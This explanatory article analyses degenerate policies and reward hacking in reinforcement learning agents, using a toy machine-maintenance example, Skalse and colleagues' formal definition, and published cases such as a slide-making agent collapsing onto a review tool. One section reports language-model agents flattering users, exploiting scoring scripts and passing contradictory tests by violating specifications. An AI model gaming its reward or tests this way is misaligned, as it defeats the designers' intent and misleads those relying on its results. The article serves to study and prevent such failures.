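# Degenerate policies and reward hacking in reinforcement learning agents on operational decision tasks

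## What is a degenerate policy, and when is it reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and learns to take high-scoring actions more often. Engineers use reinforcement learning for operational decision tasks, which are the recurring choices in running a system, such as when to service a machine, how much stock to order, what to bid for an advertising slot, or how to respond to an intruder on a computer network. The right choice usually depends on circumstances, so designers give the agent data about them.

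Some trained agents make almost no use of the data they are given. They order the same quantity every day, or never send out the repair crew, and a few of them still score well. A degenerate policy is a decision rule that follows a trivial pattern like these on a task where good decisions vary with the situation. Reward hacking means earning the programmed reward in a way that does worse on what the designers wanted. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. An agent can repeat one action because training failed, and it can exploit a faulty reward through varied behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because training longer on a faulty reward does not fix it.

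### One machine, two actions

We can define the terms with an invented example. Each morning an agent must either run a machine or service it. The machine is healthy on 90% of days and worn on 10%, and a sensor shows which. Running it earns 10 on a healthy day and loses 50 on a worn day, because a worn machine breaks. Servicing it loses 2 on any day.

The state is the machine's condition that morning. State features are the quantities the agent receives as input, here a single sensor reading. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a feature as a representation that its designers expect to be useful for the task, such as the distance to a target. Features give the agent knowledge it would otherwise have to discover, but choosing good ones is hard. Real tasks have many more features. In the compressor-maintenance task of *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of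 test problems from operations research, the agent receives forecasts of demand and electricity prices, the time since each compressor's last maintenance, the time left on any maintenance under way, and whether each compressor is eligible for more. It chooses how hard to run each compressor, whether to start maintenance and how much gas to buy from outside. Its reward is the negative of the production and purchase cost.

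A policy is a rule that maps features to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The machine has two possible sensor readings and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Healthy day | Worn day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | run | run | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Always service | service | service | −2 |
| Follow the sensor | run | service | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 |
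| Invert the sensor | service | run | −0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −6.8 |

"Always run" and "always service" are state-independent policies because they ignore the sensor reading. "Always run" is also a do-nothing policy, since it never intervenes. It makes money, and an owner who didn't know that 8.8 was possible might be content with 4.

Most tasks stretch over time, so the agent's goal is to maximize a sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the return from time t as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at time t, r₁ is the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The machine example doesn't require a value function, because each day's condition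 is independent of what the agent did the day before, and the best action is the one with the higher expected reward that day. Murphy calls such a task a contextual bandit. In maintenance, though, skipping a service today usually makes next month worse, so the agent must use the value function to account for that effect when it chooses today's action.

Training might start from a policy that runs the machine half the time, whatever the sensor shows. The agent acts under that policy, the software stores each state, action and reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent then acts under the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats. The agent has to keep trying actions that currently look poor, because if it never services a worn machine, it collects no evidence that servicing would have been better.

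Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning recur in the research on degenerate policies. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. REINFORCE, the simplest, raises or lowers the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. Actor-critic methods also learn a value function (the critic), whose estimates are compared with the results of the policy (the actor). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Q-learning instead estimates the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to make these estimates.

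### When a proxy is hackable

The averages in the table measure the true objective, which is what the machine's owner wants. The agent receives only a proxy reward, computed by a formula somebody programmed. Suppose a different department pays for breakdowns, so the program records 0 instead of −50 when a worn machine runs. "Always run" now scores 9 a day, while following the sensor still scores 8.8. Switching to "always run" raises the proxy reward by 0.2 a day but cuts real earnings from 8.8 to 4.

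*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early informal account of reward hacking, in which an objective has an easy solution that satisfies the formula but perverts its intent. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for finding no messes and disables its own vision. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a similar problem in network defence. A reward can accidentally treat restoring an ordinary user's computer as equivalent to restoring an operational server, and an agent can then maximise its score without producing a valid defence.

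The formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

With J₁ as the proxy reward and J₂ as the true reward, the definition is met when some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. For the machine, switching from "follow the sensor" (π) to "always run" (π′) raises the proxy return from 8.8 to 9 and lowers the true return from 8.8 to 4.

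A proxy reward that omits part of the task is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. If the robot's only policies are fixed lists of rooms, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

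That reassurance no longer holds once policies may involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. In the machine example, let p be the probability of running on a healthy day and q the probability of running on a worn day. The true return is 10.8p − 4.8q − 2, and the proxy with the missing repair bill gives 10.8p + 0.2q − 2. Both are linear functions of p and q. Unless two such functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in p and q raises one and lowers the other. The general proof uses the same fact, with p and q replaced by how often a policy takes each action in each state.

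The result is easy to over-read. Suppose the program records a breakdown as −40 instead of −50. Following the sensor remains the best policy under both rewards, at 8.8. The pair is hackable all the same: a policy that runs on half of healthy days and on no worn days earns 3.4 under both, while one that runs on 90% of healthy days and on every worn day earns 3.92 by the proxy and 2.92 in truth. An agent might pass through such a swap on its way to the right answer, or might never come near it. Hackability is a property of two formulas, and as Skalse and colleagues stress, it is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. To call a particular agent a reward hacker one has to show that its policy gained on the proxy and lost on the true objective against some alternative. (A later definition, built on the correlation between the two rewards, is narrower.)

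*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks of a flawed reward from hacks of a loosely constrained environment, where the reward is reasonable but a glitch or omission lets the agent bypass the task. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by rewriting it and a loose environment by correcting the simulator. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the reward and simulator together define the task.

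### Four cases that are easy to confuse

When an agent repeats one action, determining whether something went wrong, and what, requires comparing its returns on both the proxy and the true objective with those of other policies.

| Case | Proxy return | True return | Does the action vary with the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-independent hack | high | lower than available | no |
| Correct state-independent policy | high | the best available | no |
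| Failed learning | low | low | often not |
| Hack that uses the state | high | lower than available | yes |

A maintenance experiment resembles the machine example and shows how hard it can be to classify such a policy. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) simulated six bearings over 8,000 time steps, using records of real bearings run until they failed. One crew could service one bearing per step. A DQN agent received each bearing's remaining life, a highly informative feature. A service cost 25, and the penalty for a failure ranged from 100 to 10,000 across experiments. At every penalty up to 5,000, the agent let all six bearings fail. Lee and colleagues call this a degenerate zero-maintenance policy.

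It also had the lowest programmed cost of the policies they tested. With a penalty of 5,000 per failure, its cost was 37,534, compared with 49,176 for a planning algorithm that allowed no failures. The gap arises because the formula charges 1 per step for every working bearing and nothing for a failed one. Keeping six bearings turning for 8,000 steps therefore costs about 48,000 before penalties, while six bearings that run to failure accumulate only 7,534. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the owner wants. If the plant needs its bearings to turn, the formula leaves out what matters most and the agent exploited the omission. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off between cost and reliability, which is a fair reading if the owner can spare the bearings.

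They tentatively attribute the behaviour to discounting, because γ = 0.99 gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps and the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515. This seems doubtful as a full explanation, since an agent that observes remaining life can wait until failure is one step away, when discounting no longer shrinks the penalty. The undiscounted cost offers a simpler explanation, at least for penalties up to 5,000, because the experimenters kept the saved version of the agent with the lowest undiscounted cost from each training run.

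At a penalty of 10,000, the classification changes. Letting all six bearings fail now costs 67,534, well above the planner's 49,176. The DQN agent still averaged 5.7 failures and a cost of 66,856, although almost the same behaviour had scored best at a penalty of 5,000. PPO, trained on the same reward, reduced the cost to 54,780 with 1.2 failures. The DQN agent did badly by the reward it was trained on, so the fault was in learning.

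*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reports a cleaner example of failed learning, in which agents bid in a repeated auction. Bids above 5 won, and the highest possible return was 25. The agents started with bids around 10, inside the winning range. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there until training ended. A bidder that always loses pays nothing and wins nothing, so its return is zero under both the proxy and any sensible true objective. This is not reward hacking, because the agent gained nothing by it. The equivalent in the machine example is an agent that is trained on the correct reward but ends up servicing every day at −2.

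A state-independent policy can also be the right answer. If the penalty for a breakdown is 1 instead of 50, running every day earns 8.9, slightly more than following the sensor. An agent that ignores the sensor has then solved the problem, and strictly speaking its policy is not degenerate, because the task no longer has good solutions that vary with the state.

Finally, checking only for repeated actions will miss a hack that uses the state. Suppose the machine's program still omits the repair bill and also adds a bonus of 15 if the sensor reads healthy straight after a service. A worn machine doesn't read healthy until the night after its service, so only servicing a healthy machine earns the bonus. Servicing a healthy machine now scores 13, compared with 10 for running it, while servicing a worn machine scores −2, compared with 0 for running it. The policy with the highest proxy return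 therefore services the machine when the sensor reads healthy and runs it when the sensor reads worn. This policy responds perfectly to its one feature and scores 11.7, but its true return is −6.8, the worst in the first table.

### The same definition for language models

Most current discussion of reward hacking concerns agents built on large language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys long-winded answers, flattery of the user and invented reasoning, all of which can raise a score without improving the answer. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) puts tool-using models in a sandbox and records whether they exploit scoring machinery they come across while working, such as a parser or a benchmark script. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks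 whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by violating the specification.

The same definition applies to large models, with the prompt as the state and the model's output as the action. Wang and colleagues adopt the formulation by Skalse and colleagues for this setting. The failures look different, however. An operational agent often has only a handful of actions and can collapse onto one of them. Wang and colleagues observe that hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse, and that the output may appear to improve while it is getting worse.

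*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small grid-world tasks that researchers had built to study safety in reinforcement learning. Each task has an observed reward and a hidden one that stands for the designer's intent. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can score by making the plants merely look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini therefore did better than Qwen3 on the proxy but worse on the true reward, which is the reversal in the definition.

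Their most striking case fits less well. In Boat Race, a circuit with arrow tiles that reward the agent for stepping on them, GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one tile and back off it. The pattern is trivial but not state-independent, since the right step depends on which of the two cells the agent occupies. Çağatan and Zhao call it reward hacking. Yet Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, beat GPT-5-mini on both the observed reward (24.07 against 9.43) and the hidden one (48.42 against 12.66). The proxy and the true objective therefore rank these two policies the same way, and GPT-5-mini failed to find the better one.

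The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, which also raises the question of whether a model can hack a task that nobody has explained to it. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the Thinking model's 48.42, and they conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Their training runs are better evidence of actual reward hacking. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, that reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell.

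## How can a sensible-looking reward make one fixed behaviour the best choice?

In the machine example, following the sensor increases the reward only because the best action differs between healthy and worn days. Reward values that look reasonable can still make the same action best on both, and then an agent that maximizes its reward has no reason to use the sensor.

The programmed cost of a breakdown, c, shows how much freedom a designer has in setting the reward. On a worn day, running loses c and servicing loses 2, so servicing is worthwhile only if c is above 2. With a perfect sensor, that is the only condition. If the sensor instead reads 20% of worn days as healthy, an agent that follows it earns 10 on the 90% of days when the machine is healthy, loses 2 on the 8% when the sensor catches a worn machine, and loses c on the 2% when it misses one. The agent's daily average is then 9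 − 0.16 − 0.02c.

| Programmed breakdown cost | Always run | Always service | Trust the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −2 | 8.84 |
| 50 | 4 | −2 | 7.84 |
| 1,000 | −91 | −2 | −11.16 |

Trusting the sensor is the best policy for any programmed cost between 2 and 542. Below 2 the agent should always run the machine, and above 542 it should always service it. The real cost is 50, so a designer can misjudge it considerably without changing the best policy. But if the designer leaves the cost out, or inflates it past 542 to be safe, the best policy is to take the same action in every state.

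### Leaving out a cost

The program that left out the repair bill made running the machine every day the highest-reward policy, even with a perfect sensor.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on faults of this kind. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators (road traffic, pandemic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on each proxy, and evaluated them on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies were harmful, meaning they produced policies with low true reward. These were one of the four that gave a component the wrong weight, three of the four that measured the wrong quantity or left one out, and the ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road. Nine hand-picked proxies can't show how often such faults cause harm, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, where a wrong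 weight matters only once it crosses a threshold. A wrong weight that looks harmless may also become harmful with longer training. In the Atari game, an underweighted penalty for jerky movement caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew, but true reward fell when training went on for long enough.

In one clear example, an agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers at a motorway merge. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of that car's immediate neighbours. The designers want short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy reward uses average speed instead of commute time. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp and never merged.

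A made-up example with twenty cars shows why stopping scores well on average speed. Nineteen cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join, all with 3 kilometres to go. If the waiting car merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and each trip takes 120 seconds. If it stays stopped, the other nineteen drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises from 25 to 28.5. The nineteen finish in 100 seconds, but the twentieth car never arrives. Even if the simulation stops counting at 1,000 seconds, the average trip takes 145 seconds. One stationary car can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth, but its travel time keeps growing for as long as it stands there.

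Average speed was still a reasonable choice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the objective under that behaviour. When a standard model of human driving controls the cars, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when an agent optimizes for speed, because the agent may stop a car on the on-ramp for good, which people hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the proxy and true rewards at the same merge, but they measured it on their own agents' driving. The findings are compatible because the correlation depends on how the cars are driven. In the other simulators, Pan and colleagues found positive correlations, but some of those proxies were still harmful.

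Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how much true reward the agents lost when trained on a proxy. They compared these agents with a base policy, a plausible existing way of doing the task, and with agents trained directly on the true reward. The figures are median true returns over five training runs. Units differ between tasks, so returns can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
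|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three tasks, keeping the base policy would have been better for the owner than training on the proxy. In the traffic task, training on the proxy made the true return about 25 times worse.

Of these cases, the stopped cars come closest to a state-independent policy, because a car that stays on the ramp whatever the motorway looks like is making no meaningful use of its features. This is inferred from the cars' behaviour, since Pan and colleagues did not measure how much the chosen acceleration still varied with the traffic.

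It is a little odd that the larger networks were the ones that stopped, because standing still is a simpler rule than merging and even a tiny network could represent it. For this proxy, a network with one hidden layer of four units drove well enough for Pan and colleagues to use it as the trusted policy in a test of anomaly detection. Presumably the extra capacity helped agents discover that a stationary car on the ramp speeds up cars elsewhere. The change was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, in which the proxy reward rises quickly past a certain network size, the true reward drops, and the agent behaves in a qualitatively different way. They found phase transitions in four of their five harmful cases. A pilot with a small model can therefore reveal no problem with a proxy that a larger model will exploit.

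Capabilities other than size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent set its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they gave the agent in the pandemic task better information by raising the rate of random testing, the true reward also tended to fall slightly. A designer might well respond to poor results by adding sensors or finer controls, but if the reward is faulty, either could make the results worse.

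Each day, the pandemic agent chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions on a five-level scale. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward covers public health and the economy but omits the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions sooner than those with smaller ones, while few people were in intensive care, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions without visible signs of an outbreak. The policy is not degenerate, because the agents could keep the average level low only by relaxing restrictions as well as tightening them. They also did well on everything their reward measured.

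A later description of the same task sounds more like a fixed behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same simulator, with the same term missing from the reward, and reported a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. The agent receives 312 numbers a day and seems to make little use of those about infections. But strict lockdowns also lower infection rates, so a policy that responded to every rise could produce the same pattern. Giving the agent different infection figures would show whether its choice depends on them.

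The missing political cost can't fully explain permanent lockdown either, because the proxy still penalizes economic damage, which gives the agent a reason to reopen. Permanent lockdown is optimal only if that penalty is smaller than the expected health benefit even on the safest days. Two sets of experiments that omitted political cost produced noticeably different policies, so a designer can't predict the agent's behaviour just from knowing which cost is missing.

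In the glucose task, the agent sets an insulin dose every five minutes, using the past four hours of glucose readings and doses. Pan and colleagues rewarded it for reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They defined the true objective as the expected bill of a patient who can't easily afford treatment, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. There was no sudden jump in this case.

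Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the proxy mainly measures money and the true objective is the patient's health. Agents then spent less on treatment, which harmed the patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy that mostly doses like the base policy, but tends to give slightly less, can end with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Neither version shows that the agent ignores its features, because a dose that is too high or too low on average can still follow the readings closely.

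### Setting a penalty too high

A designer worried about breakdowns may set the penalty for each one at 1,000 when the real cost is 50. Trusting the sensor that misses 20% of worn days then gives an average reward of −11.16 a day, compared with −2 for servicing every day. After a healthy reading, there is still a 2.2% chance that the machine is worn, so running it has an expected reward of about −12. The agent therefore maximises its reward by servicing the machine whatever the sensor shows. This loses the owner 2 a day, whereas trusting the sensor would have earned an average of 7.84 a day at the real breakdown cost.

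The size of the penalty matters only if the agent sometimes has to pay it. With a perfect sensor, an agent that follows it never breaks the machine, and a programmed cost of a million would leave the best policy unchanged. If the sensor misses a share e of worn days, always servicing becomes the better policy once the cost exceeds 2 + 108/e. That is 542 for a sensor that misses 20% and 2,162 for one that misses 5%. A penalty that is harmless in a clean simulator can thus shut an agent down when its data are noisy. (If a breakdown really does cost 1,000, servicing every day is simply correct with this sensor, and the reward has no fault.)

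Train dispatching has the same structure. The developers of Flatland, a simplified railway simulator, ran a competition on it in 2020, sponsored by the Swiss, German and French railways. Under the rules described in *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson et al., 2021), every train starts outside the network and enters only when its agent issues a movement command. The agent may do nothing at any step, or for the whole episode. Trains can't reverse, so two that meet head-on are stuck until the episode ends and may block others. A train therefore risks getting stuck only if it enters the network.

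The official reward did not encourage trains to stay off the network. Each train lost 1 point for every step before it reached its station, on or off the network, so a train that never left got the lowest possible return. But this reward gave little information about which decisions were good, and the teams wrote their own versions with extra bonuses and penalties. Laurent and colleagues warn that if the penalties for unwanted behaviour were too strict, agents could learn that never entering the network was best. They offer this as general advice and do not report a run in which it happened or how large a penalty would cause it.

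The reward used by the best reinforcement learning team gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would make staying out the best choice. A train received 10 for arriving, lost 5 for a deadlock, and gained 0.01 for each cell of progress. A train that stays out scores 0. If we ignore the small progress term and assume a single penalty per deadlock, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of deadlock is below two thirds. With a penalty of 100, that threshold falls to about 9%. The team brought 78.5% of its trains to their stations. If all the others had ended in deadlock, entering would have averaged about 6.8 points per train under the actual penalty and −13.7 under the harsher one. Under the harsher penalty, agents as good as this team's would therefore have scored more by leaving every train in the depot. Early in training, when collisions are far more common, a much milder penalty would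 have the same effect.

Some waiting is right, so excessive waiting is hard to recognize. More trains on the network mean more deadlocks, and all the winning teams limited how many could run at once. The best reinforcement learning team trained a separate classifier to predict whether a train would arrive. It at first released only trains with a predicted chance above 0.92, then lowered that threshold over time. The runner-up, whose largest penalty was for deadlock, described its solution as too cautious because large networks could have held more trains. An excessive deadlock penalty would produce such caution, but the team did not attribute its caution to the penalty.

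*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why trains may fail to leave. The paper attributes the weakness of earlier agents to how rarely the departure decision arises. A train departs once but makes many routing choices afterwards, so training provides little experience of departures. Holding a train back also looks like a loss for that train, even when it helps the network. The paper examines a trained Flatland agent on maps where at least 90% of trains arrived. Fewer than 15% of the agent's "forward" commands were departures, and it chose to do nothing more often as traffic grew denser, so it was succeeding while holding trains back. The penalty is therefore only one of several possible reasons why an agent might never dispatch a train.

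### Paying for an action that does nothing

Suppose the machine can also stand idle for a day, at a programmed reward of 0. With the correct breakdown cost, the agent still needs the sensor. It runs the machine after a healthy reading and idles instead of servicing after a worn one, which averages 8 a day, slightly more than the 7.84 it would earn by servicing. With a breakdown cost of 1,000, the most the agent can earn by working is −2, so idling every day becomes optimal. If idling always earns 0, an agent will abandon any task on which it can't average more than 0. Lee and colleagues' bearing simulation had a version of this fault, since a failed bearing incurred no penalty from one step to the next.

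The problem is worse if an action that accomplishes nothing earns a reward. If the machine has a self-test button that earns 0.01 per press and takes no time, 801 presses earn more than a day of useful work. No designer would approve a bonus of 8.01 a day for pressing a button, but they might accept 0.01 per press because it looks negligible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify misjudging how small rewards add up over a long run as a common source of reward hacking.

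The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally. Circling still required steering and timing, so the policy was repetitive but depended on the state of the game.

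Pan and colleagues found a purer case by accident. They rewarded the pilot in the Atari game Riverraid for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator's clock keeps running. The stationary plane couldn't crash, so these agents collected reward at every step. Most of the larger agents flew better under this reward, so the problem came from combining a harmless-looking reward for survival with a simulator that let the plane survive without flying.

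A slide-making agent ended up repeating a single action. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to produce business presentations by calling one of 14 tools per turn, for up to 35 turns. The tools include ones for searching the web, writing an outline, and creating or editing slides. Another tool, review_deck, reports the current state of the presentation without changing it, and always returns success, even if there are no slides.

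After each call, the agent's reward is the change in a quality score between 0 and 1, plus a small adjustment: 0.01 for a call that succeeds, −0.02 for one that fails, and 0.1 for successfully finalizing the presentation. The designers wanted frequent feedback (a dense reward) rather than a reward given only for the outcome (a sparse one). Changes in quality add up to the final quality minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing from the quality term by going in circles. Kumar and Arunachalam cite a theorem that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem does not cover the 0.01 for a successful call, which the agent receives every time it repeats the call.

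After 1,000 training steps, the agent called review_deck on 35 turns out of 35. It collected 0.35 and made no slides.

| Training steps | Average training reward | Presentation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.544 |
| 0–49 | −0.953 | – |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | 0.724 (at step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0 (at step 300) |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (at step 1,000) |

The reward improved steadily, but the agent performed best around step 200, when it completed 95.8% of its assignments. By step 300, it made two useful calls and spent the other 33 turns on reviews. Kumar and Arunachalam at first mistook the wide spread of rewards at that stage for healthy variety, and realized their mistake when they ran the saved model.

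The paper describes the failure as reward hacking that drives a collapse onto one tool, and lists the 0.01 bonus as one of three causes. The bonus probably can't have caused the collapse alone. An average presentation from the step-200 agent has a quality of 0.724 and takes about 22 turns, which comes to roughly 1.0 with the bonuses if every call succeeds. That is nearly three times what the reviews earned, so calling review_deck forever was a poor policy when measured by the reward for a whole episode.

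Training used a harsher reward formula, which gave −2 for output that the software couldn't parse and −1 for a failed call. The highest reward in any stretch of the later training was 0, and Kumar and Arunachalam attribute those zeros to successful review calls. So during training the agent probably favoured the review tool more because it never failed than because it earned a hundredth of a point.

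Their second cause makes this more plausible. The algorithm generated attempts in pairs, scoring the better one +1 and the worse one −1 however large the difference. In a simplified case, one attempt is a review, worth 0, and the other tries to make a slide. If the slide call fails with probability f, the review gets +1 with probability f and −1 otherwise, an average of 2f − 1. When slide calls fail more than half the time, training therefore pushes the agent towards reviews, however high the reward for a good slide. The third cause is that the training objective did not penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

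Whether this was reward hacking depends on which of the two rewards counts as the proxy. Between steps 200 and 1,000, the training reward rose while quality fell to zero, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition. But the episode reward, by the estimate above, fell along with quality. An agent can therefore end up on an empty action that is far from the best policy for the reward its designers wrote down, if that action is safe and the useful ones often fail.

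## Why can training settle on one action even when the reward is right?

The slide-making agent settled on its review tool partly because its more useful calls kept failing during training. An agent can settle on one action even when the reward measures exactly what the designers want, because it learns only from the actions it tries. Once it strongly favours one action, it rarely tries the others, and the updates that could change its behaviour become very small.

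### Why a strong preference is slow to change

Take the machine with its correct reward, and suppose for the moment that the agent has no sensor. Its policy then needs only one parameter, θ, the strength of its preference for running the machine over servicing it. It runs the machine with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Running earns 4 a day on average and servicing earns −2, so the expected reward is J = 4p − 2(1 − p). A policy-gradient method changes θ in proportion to the slope of J. Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), that slope is

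dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × (4 − (−2)) = 6p(1 − p).

The slope is 1.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.059 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. The small slope at p = 0.99 does no harm, because running is the better action. But the slope is equally small at p = 0.01, where the agent services the machine on 99% of days and should be running it instead. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, finds the same factor when rewards are random. On average, the gap between two preferences grows in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in value.

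Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that random variation in the rewards does little to move a policy off an action it has settled on, because the variance of the usual update also vanishes as the policy approaches certainty. They explain that an agent can become committed to a poor action if, for example, the environment changes after training, the agent trained first on a slightly different task, or a run of noisy updates pushes it there. They propose a different update whose noise does not vanish, so a stuck policy drifts randomly until it tries another action.

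### When all states share one preference

Now suppose the agent has its sensor back. Running is better than servicing by 12 on a healthy day and worse by 48 on a worn day. Healthy days are nine times as common, so running is better by 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 48 = 6 on average. Training therefore pushes any parameter that affects both kinds of day towards running.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the agent learns to tell the days apart. Let its preference for running be b on healthy days and b + wx on worn days, where x is the sensor reading for a worn machine and w is a weight that starts at zero, as does b. As before, p and q are the probabilities of running on a healthy and a worn day. The slopes are

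- for the shared preference b: 10.8p(1 − p) − 4.8q(1 − q)
- for the sensor weight w: −4.8x q(1 − q).

If x = 1, the problem is easy. With small, exact gradient steps, q rises from 50% to about 52%, then falls as the sensor weight begins to dominate. If the sensor reports wear on a scale where x = 0.1, the shared preference dominates instead. By the time the agent runs the machine on 99% of healthy days, it also runs it on almost 99% of worn days. It then earns about 3.94 a day instead of 8.8, and it services a worn machine on roughly one morning in a thousand. The sensor weight is also changing 25 times more slowly than at the start. In theory the agent does recover, but only after q has risen so far that the chance of servicing a worn machine is below one in a billion billion.

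Rescaling the sensor reading would fix this example. But a network that must infer wear from vibration and temperature data probably has a similar problem, because it can learn to favor "run" long before it learns to recognize a worn machine.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) gives the closest theoretical treatment. Its smallest example has two equally common situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation. The policy has a separate weight for each situation and one shared bias. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, the learning signal for each is proportional to J(1 − J), the same factor as above. The shared bias makes the two signals conflict, so in some regions of policy space, performance improves in one situation while it gets worse in the other. Learning then slows near the point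 where the agent is always right in one situation and always wrong in the other, which, with two actions, means it takes the same action in both.

When Schaul and colleagues started their agents at low performance, about 20% of runs went through a stretch where total performance improved at a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. A policy that picks actions at random improves more than 10,000 times as fast. They acknowledge that low starting performance is artificial with only two actions. It is plausible with many actions.

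The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters. They also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions, or from the correct answers by supervised learning. In supervised learning, the signal is proportional to 1 − J, so it is strongest where the policy does worst. In reinforcement learning, the signal is also multiplied by J, because an agent that never takes the right action never receives the reward for it.

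### How long a wrong commitment lasts

With more than two actions, a policy can move towards the wrong one even when it has perfect information. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy first chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its preference for each action changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's value minus the policy's current average. The average starts at 0.149, so the preference for the second-best action initially grows about 4.4 times as fast as the preference for the best. The policy drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it. In an experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with a worse start spent about 8 million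 steps near a suboptimal action.

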